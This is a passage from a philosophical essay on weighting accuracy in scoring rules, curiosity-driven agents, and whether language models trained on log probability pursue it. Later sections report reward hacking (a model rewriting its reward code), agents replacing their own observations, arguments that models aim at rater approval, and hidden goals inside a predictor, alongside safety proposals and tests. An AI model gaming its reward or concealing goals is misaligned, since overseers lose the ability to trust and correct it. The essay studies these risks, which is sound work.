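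Weights can also determine which agent counts as more accurate, as the comparison between mechanics and genetics showed. An agent that could set its own weights would therefore give the most weight to whatever it already knew. For example, a botanist with a penalty of 0.05 on plants and 0.20 on physics has a total penalty of 0.65 if physics counts three times as much as plants, but 0.35 if the weights are reversed.

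Talbot avoids the repugnant conclusion by giving accuracy about some propositions no value, or almost none. He proves that this is incompatible with the standard accuracy arguments for coherence. If propositions about the lawn have a weight of zero, for example, the neighbour can have a credence of 0.6 that the number of blades is odd and 0.6 that it is even, and no coherent credences will score better. A small positive weight would restore the penalty for incoherence, but then accuracy about a large enough lawn would again outweigh accuracy about all of physics.

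A defender could let the weights shrink along the list, so that each square of lawn counted half as much as the one before it. The whole lawn would then be worth less than twice its first square, and every credence would still count for something. But the defender would need a reason why the fourth square matters half as much as the third, and a concern for accuracy doesn't supply one.

In the flood example, the weight depended on the proposition the householder was scored on, which made her rule improper. Levinstein (2018), in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, is more concerned with weights that depend on some other fact. For example, Lyndon Johnson almost lost his second bid for the US Senate, and had he lost, there would have been much less need for a detailed biography. Suppose that before the election a biographer thinks it 50% likely that Johnson got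 on with his father. She also thinks that whether he did is correlated with whether he will win, as the table shows, and that accuracy about his relationship with his father will matter nine times as much if he wins.

| | Johnson wins (weight 9) | Johnson loses (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Got on with his father | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Did not | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The case in which they got on has a weighted probability of 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.9, and the other case has 0.1 × 9 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.3. Her expected penalty is lowest at a credence of 2.9/4.2, or about 0.69, although she thinks the chance is 0.5. Levinstein proves that the problem affects every additive, differentiable and truth-directed rule whose weights depend on the truth of other propositions in this way. A rule that isn't additive might avoid the problem, but he knows of no suitable example.

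The biographer could fix the weight in advance at its expected value, here 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.2. This would restore propriety and be a sensible way to decide how much research to do. But the score would no longer equal the value of what she ended up knowing, which is what accuracy-first philosophers want epistemic utility to measure.

### Trivial truths

Philosophers have argued over similar cases without using scoring rules. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, asks whether someone who declines to spend an evening memorising the phone book for Topeka, Kansas, has missed a chance to enrich himself intellectually. Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch hold that we have some reason to be interested in every truth, though more pressing concerns usually outweigh it. Grimm disagrees, arguing that even an immortal with unlimited time would have no intellectual reason to count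 the specks of dust on a desk.

In *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, Treanor (2012) defends truth as the goal of inquiry by arguing that one true sentence can contain more truth than another. "Affan has a daughter and a son" contains more than "Affan has a daughter", and a sentence's grammar is a poor guide to how much it contains. He compares counting true sentences to measuring whisky by the number of swigs. He is answering critics who conclude that inquirers must want something besides truth, since they prefer a truth about how stars form to one about the distance between two grains of sand. The critics need two sentences that contain the same amount of truth, one better to know than the other, and they haven't provided a way to measure that amount.

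The log score provides a way to compare questions, but it does little to support the view that truth is the only goal. Learning a random seven-digit phone number improves a person's log score by log 10,000,000, or about 16.1. Learning the answer to a yes-or-no question in physics, after thinking both answers equally likely, improves it by 0.693, about 1/23 as much.

Treanor's remark that every word brings "a sea of truths" with it suggests a reply. Suppose a hundred predictions will all succeed if the physicist's theory is true and all fail if it is false. If we score each prediction separately, learning that the theory is true improves her total by 69.3, more than learning four phone numbers would. But if we score the probability she gave to the whole set of results, the improvement is still only 0.693, because she already knew that the predictions would succeed or fail together. Separate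 scoring gives the more attractive verdict, but it also lets an agent raise its total by listing the same prediction a hundred times in different words.

The result of giving every proposition equal weight therefore depends on how we divide the world into propositions. Grimm would select topics by curiosity instead. He compares a love of truth with a love of *Don Quixote*. Someone can read the novel for its own sake, because it is funny and poignant, without valuing all reading. Similarly, people can want the truth about a topic for its own sake because the topic puzzles them. Grimm thinks this puzzlement characteristically takes the form of a question about why things are one way rather than another, such as why the tide is high today when it was low yesterday.

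He distinguishes this from curiosity that grows out of practical concerns. Academics follow news about which professors are changing jobs, but most would soon lose interest in similar reports from Alpha Centauri. The distinction is useful, but people won't necessarily care about a question just because its answer would be an explanation. One example is "Why are there 53 specks of dust on this desk rather than 52?"

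Grimm also notices that we judge beliefs about trivial matters by the usual standards. If a bored patient carelessly counts the specks of dust on a waiting-room table, his belief about the number is unjustified, even though the number doesn't matter. Grimm presents this as a problem for philosophers who explain the standards by the value of the truths they help us reach. *Searching for Epistemic Norms that Matter*, a review of a later book by Talbot, offers one response. It compares norms of belief to the rules of chess, which forbid moving a pawn sideways but don't concern someone who isn't playing. On this view, the patient has broken a rule in a game with nothing at stake. That seems right, and it means that a scoring rule can measure how well he answered a question but not whether he should have asked it.

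The remaining option is to take the weights from practical stakes, as Levinstein's pragmatist does when he gives rain more weight than the number of grains of sand in the Sahara. This explains why a farmer follows the rainfall forecasts. If she sells her farm and buys a fishing boat, she will care more about the wind. Her new occupation explains why her weights change, but no measure of accuracy could explain why she wants a boat. Anyone who takes the weights from practical stakes therefore concedes that practical utility is more basic, at least in the choice of questions.

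A philosopher who rejects that concession can point out that practical stakes give the wrong weights for some purposes. Wikipedia has articles on medieval heresies, alchemy and quasars, which few readers need for any decision, and in Levinstein's example its editors turn down a well-sourced history of one man's front lawn. The editors are plainly ranking topics by something other than usefulness, and it can't be accuracy, since the history of the lawn is accurate.

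### Rewarding what an agent learns

An agent could instead earn its reward by improving its beliefs. The neighbour would then get credit for each square of lawn once, when he counted it, and nothing for continuing to know the answer. If the set of questions is fixed, this changes the final total only by a constant, because the improvements add up to the last score minus the first. For example, if an agent's log score on a question rises from −0.693 to −0.325 and then to −0.105, the two improvements add up to 0.588. The choice of reward matters when the agent chooses its own questions, because a question it has already answered offers no further improvement.

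Sajid and colleagues write the expected information gain from an observation o about a hidden state s as

E[D(Q(s | o)‖Q(s))],

the average relative entropy of the agent's new beliefs from its old ones. They connect it with the artificial curiosity that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for machines in 1991, and with models of where people direct their eyes when they search a scene.

This is very different from a reward for being surprised. Suppose an agent can watch a screen that it knows turns black or white at random, try a lever, or look at a blank wall. The lever works either 90% or 10% of the time, and the agent initially thinks the two rates are equally likely.

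| | Expected surprise, first look | Expected information gain, first look | Expected surprise once the agent knows the odds | Expected information gain once it knows the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random screen | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Lever | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error may begin with the lever, but it will eventually settle on the screen, where randomness keeps its expected reward at 0.693 per look indefinitely. An agent rewarded for correct predictions will prefer the wall because it is predictable, as a dark room would be. An agent rewarded for information about the odds will try the lever. It expects to gain 0.368 from the first pull and 0.146 from the second, and its total expected gain cannot exceed log 2, the entropy of its initial uncertainty. If it suspected that the screen followed a pattern, it might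 watch for a while, but it would lose interest as the evidence for randomness grew.

Machine learning researchers ran into this problem in practice. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let a curious agent change the channel. The agent earned its curiosity reward from prediction errors, and it learned to reach the goal much more slowly with the television there. Schmidhuber had already suggested in 1991 that a curious machine should earn its reward from improvements in its predictions instead of from its errors.

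Information gain solves the problem only if we specify what the information is about. Sajid and colleagues distinguish information about the present state of the world from information about the lasting rules by which it changes. If the colour of the screen at each moment counts as a hidden state, then every look removes log 2 of uncertainty about it, and the agent again keeps watching the screen unless we decide that momentary colours aren't worth knowing.

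The lawn is a harder case because the number of blades in each square stays the same long enough for the agent to learn it. Each new square offers a gain of log 2 about a lasting feature of the garden, so an agent rewarded equally for all such information would keep counting until it had covered the whole lawn. Rewarding learning stops the agent from pursuing noise or things it already knows, but gives it no reason to prefer learning physics to memorising a phone book.

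### A device that replaces observations

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau compared four idealised agents, each of which can use a device that replaces its observations with any others it chooses. A reward-seeking agent can have the device display the largest possible reward. A goal-seeking agent can have it display the observations it aims to make. A prediction-seeking agent can choose a constant picture and predict it perfectly. If the agent would otherwise have watched weather with a 0.7 chance of rain each day, the constant picture improves its expected log score by 0.611 a day.

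The knowledge-seeking agent has no such use for the device, because it learns nothing from a picture it has chosen itself and can't learn anything about the lever while it looks at the picture. Ring and Orseau therefore argue that only this agent will keep looking at the world.

The comparison depends on how the other agents' goals are defined. The hungry woman wants bread in her cupboard, and if she understands the device, she will know that a picture of bread can't feed her. An agent with a goal about the world, and a model good enough to distinguish the world from its own observations, could turn the device down without caring about knowledge for its own sake. The prediction-seeking agent has no such reason to refuse, because it is trying only to predict its observations, and the device does make them predictable.

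This knowledge-seeking agent suited worlds without chance, in which every unexpected observation rules out some hypothesis. In a random world it could mistake noise for knowledge. Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter corrected this in 2013 with an agent that maximises its expected information gain about which of many possible random environments it inhabits. They showed that it doesn't treat noise as information and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids inescapable traps, because it could learn little more in them. But its hypotheses include every lasting detail of its surroundings, so it would still seek to learn the contents of a phone book.

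### What people and animals want to know

Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka tested in 2009 whether monkeys want information they can't use. A thirsty monkey chose between two targets before receiving either a large or a small drink of water. Choosing one target showed it a symbol that revealed which drink was coming, while choosing the other showed it an uninformative symbol. The choice had no effect on the size of the drink or when it arrived, but the monkeys came to strongly prefer the informative target. In a later experiment, Tommy Blanchard and colleagues found that monkeys would give up some water to see an informative symbol.

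Daniel Bennett and colleagues reported in 2016 that people would also give up part of their winnings to learn the result of a lottery early, even though they couldn't use the information. An agent that valued accuracy for its own sake might do this, while one that cared only about money or water would not. But a person might also pay to end an uncomfortable wait or to start enjoying good news.

One way to separate these explanations is to compare good news with bad. If someone has an even chance of winning $10, learning the result improves her expected log score by 0.693, the same as if she had an even chance of losing $10. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain a 2018 finding by Caroline Charpentier and colleagues that people were keener to learn about lotteries when the likely outcomes were better, even though they couldn't affect the results.

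People sometimes turn down information even when it is free and useful. Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein reviewed the evidence in 2017. Investors check their portfolios less often after the market has fallen. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable brain disorder, choose not to take the test that would tell them whether they will develop it, even though the result could help them decide whether to have children or when to retire. Some of these refusals have practical explanations, since a bad result can affect a person's insurance or relationships, but the investors' behaviour is hard to explain this way.

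Low weights can't explain these cases. An investor who gave accuracy about her portfolio a weight close to zero would make little effort to look, but she would have no reason to look away if someone put the figure in front of her. For any fixed, positive weights, free evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of someone who updates correctly. To explain why she looks away, we have to add something else she cares about, such as avoiding dread, or suppose she is averse to risk or expects to misread the figure.

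We could instead suppose that accuracy matters more to her when the news is good. This may describe some optimistic investors, but it would make her score improper, like the householder's. She would then have a reason to be more confident that her fund had risen than her evidence supports.

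## Whether systems trained on the log score pursue it

Developers train language models on the log score, and Lee and colleagues give this as their main reason for treating log probability as a model's utility. Training adjusts a network's parameters using gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would change the score. Because these gradients pass through terms of the form log P, Lee and colleagues call log probability "the implicit utility function that the network is optimized to maximize".

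### Scoring text that already exists

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer gives the network part of an existing passage. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose texts beginning "The cat sat on the" continue with "mat" 60% of the time, "sofa" 30% and "roof" 10%. The log score is strictly proper, so the network gets its best expected score by giving the three words those probabilities.

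The network computes a total for each word and uses softmax to convert the totals into probabilities. If it gives "mat" a probability of 0.5, "sofa" 0.3 and "roof" 0.2, and the next word is "sofa", training pushes up the total for "sofa" in proportion to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and pushes down the totals for "mat" and "roof" in proportion to 0.5 and 0.2. Over many passages, these pushes cancel out once the probabilities match the words' frequencies. The calculation doesn't depend on what anyone does with the prediction, and the network can't change what the author wrote.

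In use, the finished model writes the next word itself, usually by drawing one at random according to its probabilities. Lee and colleagues describe this as an agent acting on its distribution. That is a fair description, but pretraining never scores the words the model draws. If it scored them by their log probability, the model would do best by always writing "mat", just as the agent with the same three probabilities did best by always eating.

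Users can make a model behave this way by lowering its temperature, a setting that plays the same role as λ, that agent's weight on entropy. Ari Holtzman and colleagues found in 2019 that text chosen to be as probable as possible tends to be bland and repetitive. Because the user chooses the temperature, training on the log score doesn't determine whether the model samples from its distribution or maximises log probability.

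*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining tends to make a model's probabilities calibrated. Suppose all the responses to which a model gives more than a certain probability have probabilities that add up to 0.5, but these responses make up only 0.4 of the training text. Scaling their probabilities down slightly would reduce the model's expected log penalty at a rate equal to the gap, 0.1. Training will therefore tend to close the gap in any network flexible enough to make the adjustment. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining.

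However, the model is calibrated about what people write, so it can still state falsehoods. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday, but the texts it learned from always answer such questions with a date. Its best prediction gives each of 365 dates an equal probability, and a date drawn from that prediction will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues show that such errors arise even if the training text contains no falsehoods. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

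### What training increases and what a system wants

A system can also learn to do well on a score without making the score its goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned to go right, which had led it to the coin during training.

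Alex Turner argues in "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) that we shouldn't expect a trained network to pursue reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations in the network led to it. If turning right led to reward, the network becomes more likely to turn right, whether or not it represents reward. The argument applies mainly to methods that adjust a network according to how well its past actions turned out. It doesn't apply to a program that explicitly searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward.

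Others think training could produce a system that aims at reward. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that people make mistakes when they rate a model's work, so a model that understood its training could earn higher ratings by aiming at the ratings than by doing what the raters intended. Training would then favour that aim. There is some evidence that this can happen. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks on which it could cheat. In a small fraction of 1% of later trials, the model rewrote the code that computed its reward, which it had never been trained to do.

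Cotra's argument depends on a model being able to gain something by aiming at the score. In pretraining it can't, because a network that computes the likely next word out of a desire for a high log score makes the same predictions, and earns the same score, as a network that simply computes it. The score therefore gives no reason to expect the desire, though it doesn't rule it out.

A pretrained model could also acquire goals from the people whose writing it predicts. To continue a letter from an ambitious politician, it has to represent ambition, and when it writes in the politician's voice, it may act ambitiously. These would be human goals, however, and few people aim to make their own behaviour probable.

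### Training on the model's own answers

Developers train current assistants with reinforcement learning as well as the log score, so Lee and colleagues describe these systems poorly when they say that developers train modern neural networks "almost exclusively" on the log score. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response and receives a reward for completing a task or pleasing the people who rate it, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The model's own choices determine what it is scored on, so its situation is closer to that of an agent that can change the distribution of outcomes.

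The logarithm still appears when developers train a system on rewards. A common method raises the log probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so developers can estimate the gradient of expected reward from a sample of responses. The method maximises expected reward, so the presence of log P in the gradient doesn't show that log P is the utility.

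Some developers also penalise the model for moving away from its pretrained distribution, P₀. If the penalty is λ times the relative entropy D(Q‖P₀), the best distribution of responses Q is proportional to

P₀(o) × exp(R(o)/λ),

where R(o) is the reward for response o. Suppose a pretrained model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.3, a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns nothing and λ is one half. After ideal training, the model will give the right answer with probability 0.76.

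Assistant training comes closest to Lee and colleagues' formula here, because the reward directly affects log probability. In the example, the log odds rise by exactly 2, the difference in reward divided by λ. But we can recover the reward only from the *change* in log probability. If two phrasings of an answer are equally good but one is more common in the training text, the model will still give that one a higher probability. Anyone who read its log probabilities as utilities would conclude that it preferred the common phrasing, although both earned the same reward.

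Reinforcement learning makes it more plausible that a model has goals, because it selects responses for their results, but less plausible that the goal is log probability. It can also undo some of the calibration gained in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than before.

### Training for accuracy to avoid an agent

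In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI, which would learn to give accurate probabilities and have no goals of its own. They accept that a system trying to maximise the long-term accuracy of its predictions would be dangerous, because it might act to make the world more predictable. Their plan works only if developers can train a system to predict accurately without giving it accuracy as a goal.

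Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would generate theories to explain the data, giving more weight to those that were short and fitted well. An inference machine would answer questions by averaging over the theories. Training would use a fixed set of data and change only the system's parameters. Each question would have a single correct probability, so the system couldn't choose among equally good answers according to their effects. It would keep no memory from one question to the next. Users could also ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, which would remove any incentive to make a self-fulfilling forecast.

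Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the proposal at LawZero, a non-profit organisation, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They attribute unintended goals to two parts of current training, the imitation of human writing and rewards that depend on how people react. To avoid imitation, they would label every statement with its source. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the data would record only that the website made the claim. The Predictor, the part of the system that gives probabilities, would separately estimate whether the claim is true. Someone's stated wish to survive would likewise be evidence about that person, and training would not push the Predictor to copy it.

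The training penalty would be zero only if the Predictor gave exactly the probabilities that Bayes's rule derives from the data and its prior. Strict propriety gives an honest forecaster the same kind of guarantee. Developers would also have to avoid rewarding the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. They couldn't even choose between two versions by comparing their errors after release, since that could favour a version whose answers had made events easier to predict.

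Bengio and colleagues derive a limit on the risk that training will produce a dangerous Predictor anyway. By "dangerous" they mean that, even with a safety check screening its answers, its chance of causing a given serious harm would be above a chosen threshold. The risk is at most

C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with similar training penalties, before training favours any of them, and C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a dangerous Predictor would have to make many coordinated errors, and that C is modest because nothing in training rewards those errors. The theorem itself takes a limit on C as an assumption. The proposal also leaves important engineering undone. For example,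 it lists requirements for labelling the data but gives no complete method of doing it.

A Predictor might still contain a hidden agent that predicted accurately until it had a chance to do something else. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that a theory containing hidden goals would need a longer description. Ten extra bits would make it about 1,000 times less probable before any evidence came in. The argument is reasonable against elaborate schemes, but nobody knows how many bits a simple goal would need. Bengio and colleagues say the problem needs more research.

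Even a Predictor without goals could become part of an agent if a program used it to generate plans and then carried them out. LawZero's design therefore keeps any such program separate and uses the Predictor to estimate whether the program's actions would cause harm. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a program proposing to install a software patch, and recommends combining the Predictor's estimates with independent verification and operational controls.

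### Telling a predictor from an agent

If log probability is the utility of a network trained on fixed text, the network should favour outcomes it considers probable once it can influence them. Bengio and colleagues need such a network to keep reporting what the evidence supports, even when a different report would score better.

Experimenters could compare these predictions by training two otherwise identical networks on fixed records, one with the log score and one with the Brier score, and then giving both an accurate description of how their forecasts would affect a bank run. In the earlier bank example, a network that simply predicted would announce the self-consistent probability, 0.6. One that pursued its log score would announce about 0.82, and one that pursued its Brier score would announce a probability of 1. If each network exaggerated by the amount that maximised its own expected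 training score, that would be strong evidence that it pursued the score.

A simpler experiment would let a language model choose the text it had to predict next, either a page of random digits or one sentence repeated many times. A model that pursued a high log score would choose the repeated sentence. But a model might also choose it because people in its training text would, so experimenters would have to check which text it predicts a person would choose. Even if small models did not pursue a high score, larger ones might.

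Lee and colleagues could respond that log probability is only a useful way to describe a network and they make no claim about what it would pursue. These experiments wouldn't count against that position, but training on the log score wouldn't support it either, because a theorist can describe any network with positive output probabilities this way.

### Changing the scoring rule

Researchers have already changed how they grade language models, with the aim of improving the models' answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model assigns a 10% probability to an answer, its expected score is 0.1 points for guessing and zero for saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't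 know". They also asked a DeepSeek model three times for the birthday of one of their team, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. We would expect this behaviour if their argument is right, but a few examples can't show that grading caused it.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.75, the deduction is 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). A model that is 70% sure would then expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points from answering and should say "I don't know", which scores 0, while one that is 80% sure would expect 0.2 points and should answer. Apart from the scale, this is the same as deciding whether to pay t for Schervish's ticket, which pays 1 if the answer is right.

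*Beyond Binary Rewards* gives a model that states a confidence of q a reward of 1 − (1 − q)² if its answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. The same reward can be described in terms of tickets that pay 1 if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. If tickets are offered at prices spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model buys only those priced at q or less, the reward is exactly twice its average profit per ticket offered.

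The researchers tested this reward by training Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one, both or neither of the paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They trained one version with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward and another with the reward that includes the Brier term. The table also shows the model before reinforcement learning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence.

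| Version | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. The results were similar when the researchers trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy on mathematics was 72.7% with the Brier term and 72.9% without it, and calibration error was 0.10 with the term and 0.26 without it.

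The Qwen model had a high error before reinforcement learning, whereas pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated. The GPT-4 comparison used the probabilities the model gave to the answers A, B, C and D, which pretraining scores directly. The Qwen model wrote its confidence as a number in its response, and pretraining scores such a number only as a prediction of what a person would write. This difference in how confidence was measured can be only part of the explanation, because the models and questions were different too.

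The researchers also instructed the Brier-trained model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence. The same instruction reduced the calibration error of the model with the right-or-wrong reward only from 0.37 to 0.34. The Brier-trained model had an error of 0.09 without the extra reasoning, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The Brier-trained model was still overconfident on unfamiliar questions, where its confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1.

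A scoring rule can also affect which answers a model gives, as the log score did when it gave a higher score to an answer certain to be wrong than to an uncertain one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* warns that rewarding calibration alone can have a similar effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats that paper's advice to reward correctness as well and to use the Brier score.

These experiments show that changing the rule changes what models report, but a well-calibrated model might be pursuing a good grade or might have learned to report its confidence. Its better calibration on the six other datasets, where it received no reward, fits either explanation. Experimenters could distinguish the two by telling the model that they will now grade its confidence by absolute distance, while still asking for its honest confidence. When 70% sure, a model that pursues good grades will report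 100%, and one that has learned to report its confidence will report 70%. A model that specifically pursued a low Brier penalty would also report 70%, so experimenters would need something like the bank forecast to detect that goal.
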